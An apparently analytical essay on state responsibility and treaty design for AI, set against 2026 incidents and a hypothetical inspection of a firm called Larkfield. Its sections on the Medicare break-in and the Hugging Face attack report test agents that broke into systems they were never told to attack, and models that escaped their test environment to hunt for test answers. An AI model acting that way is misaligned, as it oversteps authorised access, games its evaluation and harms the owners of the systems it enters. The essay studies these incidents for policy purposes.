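The International Court of Justice holds a state responsible for a private group's acts if the state had "effective control" of the specific operation. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal called this standard too strict for organised armed groups and required only "overall control", such as helping to plan a group's general military activity. The Court kept its own standard in 2007, when it held that Serbia had not committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to prevent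 it. The strict standard lets a government benefit from a private group's crimes if it stays out of the details. The looser one could make governments responsible for many acts they did not choose, though the tribunal limited it to organised groups, mainly military ones. Under either standard, a government that subsidises a developer and buys its models does not control what the developer's agents do in a particular test.

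When an AI agent acts unlawfully while carrying out a state's lawful instructions, the state's responsibility could depend on who was operating the agent. According to the commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private contractor does not generally take the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. Suppose a health ministry hires Larkfield to compile foreign spending figures, and Larkfield's agent breaks into a hospital network to find them. The state would probably not be responsible for the break-in. If the ministry ran the agent itself, the state probably would be responsible, because Article 7 attributes official conduct to the state even when it exceeds instructions.

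Attribution would be much easier if a government used agents for its own cyber operations. Just Security, an American forum on law and security policy, warned that losing control of such agents could be much more serious than this summer's incidents, because someone would have explicitly told them to attack real targets.

Article 11 requires more than approval after the event. Militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the seizure and decided that the hostages would stay. In 1980 the Court found no proof that the militants had been acting for Iran at first, but it held that Khomeini's endorsement and decision had turned the occupation into an act of the state. Iran was also responsible for the first days because it had failed to protect the embassy.

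### The duty of due diligence

A state's duty to prevent private parties from harming other countries goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. Sulphur dioxide from the privately owned plant damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state when the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal awarded damages and limited the smelter's emissions. The award is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for earlier damage and to let the tribunal decide the rest.

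In the Corfu Channel case, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in October 1946 and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The judges relied on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to other states' rights, although Albania had not agreed to any such obligation. They would not presume knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian waters, but they let Britain prove it by inference, since a victim can rarely collect evidence in another country.

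*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a mill that a Finnish company had built on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina. The Court held that a state must have appropriate rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators (paragraph 197). It also held that general international law requires an environmental assessment before an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border (paragraph 204). Argentina failed to prove that the mill had polluted the river in breach of the two countries' treaty. But Uruguay had broken that treaty by authorising the project before informing the joint river commission, so a state can breach a duty to inform even if nobody proves harm.

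In its climate opinion of July 2025, the Court explained how this duty relates to attribution. Some governments had argued that private companies' emissions are not attributable to states. The Court answered that states have a duty to regulate private actors and that failing to do so is the state's own omission, so the question of attributing the companies' conduct "does not arise" (paragraph 428). A state is responsible if it fails to take all the measures within its power to prevent significant harm, not simply because harm occurs (paragraph 409). Foster (2025) reads the opinion as requiring states to do their utmost to mitigate climate change.

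It is less certain that the duty covers AI agents. Three of the four cases concerned the environment, and the commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, apply only to harm through "physical consequences". In 2015 a UN group of government experts included among its voluntary norms a duty not to knowingly allow harmful cyber operations from a state's territory. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal belief needed to make due diligence a general obligation under international law.

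The argument for applying the duty is still fairly strong. *Corfu Channel* did not involve pollution, and its reasoning does not depend on the weapon being a mine. But Australia would be relying on a general rule whose existence the home state disputes.

### The Medicare break-in

OpenAI was testing an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where researchers look up aggregate figures, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. According to OpenAI's notification, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and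 read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access.

Emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament in November show how slowly the news spread. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, which was still the date in the United States when it happened.

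| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Its agent enters the portal | Its systems do not detect the entry |
| By 12 August | Its security team records the incident after reviewing past tests and training runs | Does not know |
| 10 September | Emails a mailbox for security tips from the public | Overlooks the email |
| 11 September | | Security staff find it in a daily check |
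| 15 September | | Staff confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | | The prime minister's office learns of the break-in |
| 24 September | | Albanese makes it public |

OpenAI told Australia about the break-in 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after the company recorded the incident. The company attributed this second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Albanese also objected to its use of a public mailbox. His complaint is fair, but the Australian side was slow too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the break-in.

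It is unclear when the US government learned of the break-in. The latest it could have found out was when Albanese announced it in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

### Whether Australian sovereignty was breached

The rule protecting sovereignty binds states, so OpenAI could not violate it unless its conduct was attributable to a state. Just Security likewise describes the rule as prohibiting states from using AI agents to undermine other states' sovereignty. Even if an American agency had run the agent, Australia's case would have been uncertain, because governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace and what violates it.

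| View | Supporters | The Medicare entry, if a state had done it |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty is a principle, and only other rules, such as non-intervention, forbid specific acts | Britain | Probably lawful |
| Sovereignty is a rule, but a breach requires more than negligible effects, such as damage or lost function | Germany and many academic experts | Probably lawful |
| Sovereignty is a rule, and unauthorised entry by a state can be enough | The African Union and, broadly, France | Unlawful |

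The United States has taken a position close to Britain's. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel said that state practice did not support a rule against every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace.

*Corfu Channel* supports the case for a strict rule. After the explosions, Britain swept the strait for mines without permission, partly to collect evidence, and the Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty even though the sweep did no damage. Similarly, foreign police may not enter a government office even if they break nothing. But governments spy on one another's networks all the time, and most lawyers do not regard spying as unlawful in itself, and reading a few internal files looks more like spying than like minesweeping.

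The middle view is probably the best reading of current practice. On that view, the small test file the agent left behind would not turn the entry into a breach. The entry wasn't coercive either, since nobody made a demand of Australia or took a decision away from it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the entry "unauthorised" and its impact "relatively minor". Disabling the payment of Medicare benefits would be a much clearer breach if a state had sent the agent.

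A state could not avoid that result just because the agent had acted autonomously. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, argues that states may develop and use autonomous cyber tools as long as the effects stay within their own territory or jurisdiction, but that using them can be unlawful if it affects other countries.

### Why attribution to the United States probably fails

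OpenAI is not an organ of the United States under Article 4, and looking up health spending during an internal test is not an exercise of governmental authority under Article 5. Under Article 8, Australia would have to prove that American officials ordered or controlled this test, and no public evidence suggests that they did. Government contracts with OpenAI would not establish this unless the test was part of the contracted work, and even then a lawful request for research would probably not be enough. The United States appears to have had far weaker links to this test than to the contras, and even those links were not enough to make it responsible for the contras' conduct.

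Under Article 11, the remaining basis for attribution, the United States would have to adopt the break-in as its own act, and it has no reason to do so. Defending OpenAI against foreign criticism, or opposing global regulation as Kratsios did at the Security Council, would not count as adopting what the agent did.

Many governments promote their banks, oil companies and carmakers without becoming responsible for everything these companies do abroad. This weakens the argument that the United States should answer for its AI companies because it treats them as national assets, though the argument is reasonable as a political one.

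### Due diligence before and after notice

Australia's better argument is that the United States failed to regulate OpenAI properly. Australia would have to show that the United States knew, or should have known, of a risk of serious harm and did not take reasonable measures against it.

Before the break-in, the US government had general warnings that advanced models could help hackers. Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 that state-sponsored hackers had misused its technology, as Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* recalled. That was not a warning about this test, or about agents that break into systems nobody told them to attack. A careful regulator might still have required developers to:

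- restrict internet access when testing agents with reduced safeguards
- record what the agents do and check the records promptly
- report break-ins to the authorities and to the victims within days

The reporting rule for large training runs that President Trump revoked might not have caught this test, but it would have given officials more information about the developers. Washington could reply that it had a computer-crime law and worked with companies on testing. But *Pulp Mills* requires appropriate rules, and the American law was a poor fit for an accident of this kind. Weil pointed out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the law covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. A victim who sued for negligence instead would have to prove what reasonable care means in a field where the developers hold most of the evidence.

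Even if American regulation was inadequate, Australia would struggle to show significant harm. The agent read aggregate statistics and internal file names, the government found no wider compromise of the network, and the deputy prime minister played down the impact. The cost of the investigation is a loss, but probably not a serious enough one. Australia would have a much stronger claim if inadequate regulation had led to a hospital losing its patient records.

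OpenAI's knowledge in August was not automatically the US government's. This gives governments an incentive not to ask for incident reports, because they can then more easily say that they did not know. The International Court of Justice limited that defence in the 2007 genocide case, where it held that the duty to prevent begins when the state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it. A state that has been warned about a dangerous industry therefore cannot safely rely on its failure to ask for information.

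Once the US government knew about the break-in, due diligence would have required it to find out whether the agent or others like it still had access to foreign systems, make OpenAI keep its records, and help Australia investigate. It should also have considered whether its rules needed to change. Refusing to do any of this would be a stronger basis for a claim than the break-in itself. Australia's published position is that a state aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory should take reasonable steps to end it if it can. That wording fits a continuing attack better than one that ended months before anyone reported it.

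### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July was far larger, but it gave other governments a weaker legal claim. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with reduced safeguards. Ballard Spahr (2026), an American law firm, reports that on 9 July the models found a vulnerability in the software that separated the test environment from the internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to their test. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed about 17,000 actions by the intruder, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July.

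Hugging Face is an American company, so the incident mainly involved one American company's models attacking another's computers. A foreign state could complain only about effects on its own territory, systems or people, for example if the intruders had copied its foreign ministry's private files from the platform.

The attack matters more for what the US government could foresee afterwards. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that it was responsible, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Tech Policy Press. After 21 July, officials could hardly call an agent's escape from a test unforeseeable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar point about lawsuits in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, saying that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The United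 States can still plead surprise over the Medicare break-in, which took place three weeks before the attack, but it could not easily do so over a similar break-in in 2027.

The attack also led OpenAI to review its past tests, where it found the Medicare incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the episode showed a need for better information-sharing requirements. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare incident within, say, three days of recording it, American officials could have warned Australia in mid-August.

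California filed the first major government lawsuit over the attack. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same challenge and that it had already strengthened its safeguards. The complaint also mentions attacks on foreign government systems holding medical information, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, which cites MediaPost. Article 4 treats California's officials as organs of the United States, so Washington could cite the lawsuit as evidence of diligence, even though the White House opposes much AI regulation.

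### Private activity in outer space

States can agree by treaty to take responsibility for what companies do, without proof that the state controls them. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each party internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. These terms were a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to leave room for companies.

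China relied on Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty in December 2021, when it told the UN that its space station had twice manoeuvred to avoid satellites belonging to SpaceX, an American company. It reminded other parties to the treaty that they are responsible for private activities in space. The United States disputed that there had been a significant risk of collision, but under the article China could raise the matter with it whether or not the US government controlled the satellites.

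The Liability Convention of 1972 adds a duty for launching states to pay for damage that their space objects cause on the Earth's surface, even if nobody was at fault (Article II). This rule covers private satellites too. The Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars after a state-owned Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978.

An AI treaty on this model would require Larkfield's home state to authorise Larkfield's training run and supervise it during and after the run. Australia could bring a complaint about OpenAI's agent directly to the United States, without proving US instructions or effective control. It would still have to identify a rule that the agent had broken, such as a ban on entering foreign government computers. If the treaty copied the Liability Convention's definition of damage, which covers death, injury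 and damage to property, Australia might not recover the cost of investigating a harmless intrusion.

A company can try to evade supervision by operating from another country. In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, sent four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after an American regulator had refused permission because the satellites might be too small to track. Swarm later paid a $900,000 penalty. The regulator could punish Swarm because it still needed American licences. An AI developer can rent foreign computing power more discreetly than a start-up can book a foreign launch, and if it also moved its staff and incorporation abroad, its old home state would have little power over it.

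The Outer Space Treaty requires the "appropriate" state to authorise and supervise private space activities, but does not say how to identify that state. An AI treaty should make all of a developer's home states responsible, since otherwise Britain and the United States could each leave the supervision of Google DeepMind to the other. Responsibility is even harder to assign when a model's weights are published, because thousands of people in different countries can run and modify copies of it, whereas a satellite has one operator at a time. A government could also license developers freely and never check on them, although it would still be responsible for the results.

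Governments accepted Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty when there was almost no private space industry. A similar rule for AI would make them responsible for a large industry whose products reach most countries, and a state with many developers would have good reason to refuse it.

### Sponsored companies on the seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets up a stricter system for mining the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The minerals there are the "common heritage of mankind" (Article 136), and nobody may acquire rights to them outside the convention's rules (Article 137). A company needs both the sponsorship of a state party and a contract with the International Seabed Authority (Article 153). The sponsoring state must ensure that the company complies with the convention, but is not liable for damage if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to secure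 compliance (Article 139).

Nauru, a Pacific island state, had sponsored a seabed mining company but could not afford to pay for a disaster at sea. At its suggestion, the International Seabed Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an advisory opinion on the responsibilities and liability of sponsoring states. In February 2011, the Chamber advised that a sponsoring state must exercise due diligence to ensure that the company meets its obligations, but does not have to guarantee that it will. The state must adopt and enforce laws, because a contract with the company is not enough. It also has direct duties, such as applying a precautionary approach. The standard of diligence can become stricter as knowledge improves or the activity becomes riskier.

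The Chamber held that developing countries must generally meet the same standard as rich ones. It feared that companies would otherwise register in states with weak rules, which would become sponsors "of convenience". If a sponsor does everything required of it but its company cannot pay for the damage, the victims may get nothing. The Chamber suggested that the authority consider a trust fund to cover such damage.

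The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, had explored the Pacific seabed through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, under contracts with the International Seabed Authority. In March 2025 it announced that it would instead seek permission to mine under a 1980 American law, bypassing the authority. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and the company's American subsidiary applied five days later. In January 2026 the US government combined the exploration and mining stages of the procedure, and the company filed a new application.

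The United States has never joined the convention and regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. The authority and many governments reply that the convention's ban on mining outside its system has become binding on all states. Their argument is strong for the many states that have ratified the convention but weaker for the United States, which signed but never ratified a 1994 agreement revising the mining rules and has long claimed the right to license its own companies. Nauru and Tonga can supervise the subsidiaries they sponsor, but neither sponsors the American subsidiary. Treaty parties still have some influence, because mining needs ships, ports and smelters, and the company has relied on a Swiss-based contractor and a Japanese processor. Switzerland and Japan have both ratified the convention and could refuse to recognise rights granted under American law alone.

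Under the seabed model, Larkfield would need a contract with an international body before training an AI, as well as a sponsoring state with adequate laws. The body could cancel the contract if Larkfield broke its terms, without waiting for the home state to act. The home state would face less risk than under the space model because it would be liable only for its own lack of diligence. But unlike the seabed, which belongs to no state, a data centre is on a state's territory, so governments would be giving an international body a say over activity that they alone now permit or forbid. Larkfield could also look for a lenient sponsor or move to a country outside the treaty. If the United States stayed out, OpenAI could avoid the treaty without moving.

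## Inspecting private facilities under a treaty

Foreign inspectors have entered privately owned chemical plants thousands of times under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 parties. The convention is the most detailed working example of a treaty that regulates companies through their governments, and an AI treaty could use much of its method.

### From the treaty to the plant

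The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons (Article I) but places no duties on companies. Each state must make it a crime for companies and people on its territory to do what the convention bans (Article VII(1)). It must also set up a national authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague (Article VII(4)). Britain's is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers declarations, inspections and licensing.

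National law requires a chemical company to send its figures to the national authority, which then declares the plant to the OPCW every year. If the figures are wrong, the company may have broken national law, but the state has to answer to the other parties to the treaty.

Many chemicals that can be used in weapons also have peaceful uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts them into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. A further category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons. Declared Schedule 1 facilities are open to inspection however much they produce. For other facilities, the duties depend on how much they handle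 each year.

| Chemical | The state must declare the site above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2 ingredients for weapons, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

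The inspection threshold is generally ten times the declaration threshold, according to *Thresholds*, a guide from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC). This spares small plants an inspection while keeping them on record.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds determine which sites inspectors routinely visit, not what is legal. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a banned purpose, whether or not the treaty lists it (Article II(1)). An AI treaty could likewise use the size of a training run to choose which sites to inspect, and still ban a dangerous use of a small model.

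### Routine inspections

The OPCW selects a plant and notifies the state, normally 48 hours before inspectors reach a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours before they reach a Schedule 3 site or another organic chemical plant. Inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at the others, unless the state agrees to more. According to UK government guidance (2016), their job is essentially to "verify the accuracy" of the declaration and confirm that the plant's activities are consistent with the convention. Escorted by national officials, they tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and may take samples.

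In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 sites, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at plants that make other organic chemicals. The organisation planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the director-general warned in March that rising costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might keep it from completing the 2026 plan. By the end of August 2025 it had carried out 4,891 industry inspections since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

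The OPCW's finances have since worsened. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December. An AI inspectorate that relied on the United States for much of its budget would have the same weakness while inspecting many American companies. A fee on each declared data centre would make it less dependent on one government, provided national law required companies to pay.

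### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover only declared sites, and a government making chemical weapons would be unlikely to declare the factory. Article IX therefore lets any party request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The 41-state Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. If the Council doesn't block the request, the accused state has no right to refuse the inspection.

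No state had requested a challenge inspection by late October 2025, according to the OPCW, which has only held practice exercises. The organisation's staff cannot start one. When governments accused one another over chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war, the director-general said that his secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative.

Governments have probably avoided requesting challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly for political reasons. A government that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it got its information, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. The accused state may also retaliate with a request of its own. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons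 Convention* (2019) argued that they should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection would have been lawful and might have produced evidence that other governments accepted, but it could not have punished the attack or deterred another in the way the three governments intended.

Even a challenge inspection does not mean unrestricted entry. Managed access lets inspectors check compliance without seeing protected secrets. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex allows the inspected state to:

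- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment and displays, and log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to finding out whether listed chemicals are present
- let inspectors choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them

A state that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, a state that covers a machine might let them measure the pipes leading into it. The state may also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site, which gives it time to prepare. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, which helps them find drums of chemicals but would not help if the evidence could be sent out over a network cable.

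### Confidentiality

The OPCW must inspect in the least intrusive way that meets its objectives and ask only for the information it needs (Article VIII(5)). Inspectors can set their chemical analysers to compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, so they need not learn what else the plant makes.

The convention's Confidentiality Annex requires OPCW staff to sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. States may also reject individual inspectors, but only before receiving notice of an inspection. If an inspector leaks a trade secret anyway, the OPCW is not liable, so the company depends on its own government for compensation. American law lets companies bring such claims against the United States. An AI company would want at least as much protection, because a stolen copy of its model weights could be worth more than anything an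 inspector could learn at most chemical plants.

### The limits that the United States added

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The convention forbids reservations, but the United States limited the treaty's effect through conditions the Senate attached to its approval and through a 1998 implementing statute.

American authorities must get a search warrant if a company refuses to admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A routine inspection requires only an administrative warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that workplace safety inspectors generally need such a warrant to enter a business without its consent, and that they can get one by showing that they chose the business under a neutral plan. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so the authorities must show a judge probable cause to suspect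 a violation. Part X of the convention's Verification Annex expressly allows for constitutional limits on searches, so the warrants are compatible with the convention in principle, but another government might have to give its intelligence to an American court before inspectors can enter.

Under section 307 of the statute, the President may also refuse any inspection that he determines may threaten national security. This is much harder to reconcile with Article IX, which gives the accused state no such right. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which largely reflects customary international law on this point, a state may not use its own law to excuse a breach. Although section 307 would protect the President in an American court, it would therefore not excuse a breach of the treaty by the United States.

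The Senate also required that samples taken in the United States stay there for analysis. Under the convention, at least two approved laboratories normally analyse any sample that leaves the site. American laboratories could do this, but other governments might still doubt a result that cleared an American plant if only Americans had checked it.

An AI treaty would probably be subject to all three limits. The warrant rule would be manageable if data centres were chosen for inspection under a neutral plan. A ban on sending model weights abroad would be sensible, since inspectors can test a model where it is. The president's power to refuse inspections would do the most damage, because China would be unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors if the White House could keep them out of any American one.

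### Bond v. United States

Federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. After learning that her husband was the father of her best friend's child, Bond had spread an arsenic compound and another toxic chemical on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob. The friend suffered only a minor burn on her thumb.

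In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Carol Anne Bond's conviction under the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention could not stand. Writing for six of them, Chief Justice Roberts said that the convention created obligations for countries and did not become enforceable domestic law until Congress passed the statute. He read the statute narrowly because prosecuting ordinary assaults is normally left to the individual American states, and the majority would not assume that Congress meant to take over that role unless it said so clearly.

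Justice Scalia thought the words of the statute plainly covered Bond and that Congress had no power to pass such a law. The majority avoided the question of Congress's power and left in place *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which upheld a statute protecting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty, whether or not Congress could have passed it without the treaty.

The decision is a smaller obstacle to AI oversight than it might seem. Frontier developers buy chips and sell services across the country and abroad, so Congress could regulate them under its power over interstate and foreign commerce, even without a treaty. Drafters would mainly need to say clearly which companies and activities the statute covers. But a treaty could not remove constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Court refused to let an international agreement deprive American civilians of a jury trial, and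 a researcher could make a similar free-speech argument against a treaty that restricted what scientists may publish.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency had been inspecting civil nuclear plants for decades before inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention began. Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. Each state reports how much material it has and where. Inspectors compare the reports with plant records, measure samples of the material, and use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits.

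This system failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which inspectors discovered only after the 1991 war. Part of it was at a site they had visited regularly, in buildings Iraq had never declared. The agency responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. States that adopt it must also declare uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take swabs that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. Article 7 provides for managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a weapon.

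Inspections of uranium enrichment companies are a particularly good precedent for AI, because a centrifuge's design is both a trade secret and a security risk. In the early 1980s, the countries with this technology agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency on how to inspect it. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, without advance warning and within about two hours of asking. They follow an agreed route and look for changes to the pipework that would suggest weapons-grade production, which they can do without seeing inside a centrifuge.

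The United States has no duty to accept safeguards because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state. President Johnson nevertheless offered in 1967 to open civil plants to inspection, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections would not disadvantage only their industries. An American version of the Additional Protocol took effect in 2009. It excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance to the United States" and to associated places and information, and the United States decides what qualifies.

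The exclusion matters little for nuclear safeguards, since everyone already knows that the United States has nuclear weapons. But if an AI treaty limited everybody's training runs and the Pentagon used Larkfield's model, an exclusion in the same words could hide a run that the treaty was supposed to limit.

### The failure of the biological-weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has never had an inspectorate. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol under which states would have declared certain laboratories and production plants and accepted randomly chosen visits. Any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation. The negotiations collapsed after the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that no further changes to the text could save it. He argued that it would not catch cheats and would put national security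 and confidential business information at risk.

Several American allies had been willing to accept the draft text. It included managed access, and chemical companies were already subject to inspections, so the argument about trade secrets was not very strong by itself. Part of the security concern was that visits could expose American biodefence work. Newspapers reported some of that work in September 2001, including a project to build a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and other governments might well have questioned whether it was purely defensive.

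The objection that inspections would be ineffective was stronger than the one about secrecy. A vaccine plant can grow a dangerous organism with its ordinary equipment and clean up within hours, and a weapon may need only a small amount. If inspectors cannot tell a weapons laboratory from an honest one, the visits burden honest companies and the other parties learn very little. An AI treaty would therefore need to give its inspectors something to measure, as well as show that they can keep secrets.

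### What an AI treaty would declare and check

Computing power is the best thing for a treaty to monitor, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board. A state could declare to an international agency the chips on its territory, the data centres that hold them and any training run above a threshold. Cloud providers could check that a developer had declared its run before renting it a large cluster.

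*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how a state might check such declarations if the other side was determined to cheat. Some of the methods are ready, but Scher and Thiergart judged that most would take years of research and development.

| What inspectors want to know | Method | State of the technique |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a site holds | Counting, seals and cameras | Available now, with physical access |
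| Where chips are, without a visit | Timing signals between the chip and known servers | Needs chips that are harder to tamper with |
| What the chips have been doing | Rerunning parts of the declared work in a trusted data centre | No data centre that rival states both trust |
| Whether chips could be part of a large run | Restricting the network links between them | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
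| How a model performs in a test | Running the test inside protected hardware | Early versions exist, but a state might break them |
| What a model's internal workings show | Interpretability research | Not reliable enough |

The restriction on network links relies on a difference between training and ordinary use. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips serving customers mainly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but giving each group only a narrow connection to the outside. The groups could then serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together.

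Protected hardware, usually called confidential computing, could keep model weights secret during an inspection, as the chemical analysers do for a plant's formulas. The developer supplies the weights and the inspectors supply a secret set of test questions. Both sides read the test code, and the chip reveals only the final score. Recent chips already have this feature. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that it is unlikely to withstand a state's full efforts to break it, and states would have the most to gain from doing so.

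More ambitious designs would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to record or restrict what the chip does, and enclose both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The most optimistic expert the board consulted estimated that hardware of this kind would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it would never work between rival states.

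The board also expects some governments to see verification as "an overly intrusive form of governance of their domestic matters". This resembles the sovereignty objection, which a state largely gives up when it ratifies the treaty.

### An inspection of Larkfield's data centre

Suppose Larkfield's home state has joined an AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Larkfield has declared its 50,000 chips and a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which the treaty allows. During the run it sent the agency a digital fingerprint of the model about every three hours, 1,000 in all. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the weights, but if Larkfield later changed its account of the run, they would no longer match it.

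In a hypothetical inspection, the treaty agency uses a computer to select a site at random and gives the national regulator 48 hours' notice. The company that runs the site objects to the visit, so the regulator obtains an administrative warrant. Six inspectors arrive with national escorts and hand over their phones. Staff have wiped the whiteboards and covered the screens that show how the model is built.

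On the first day the inspectors check that the chips are there. They can examine a random sample instead of all 50,000. If 1 per cent were missing, checking 300 places at random would give them about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty. They also compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and check the seals and cameras from the previous visit.

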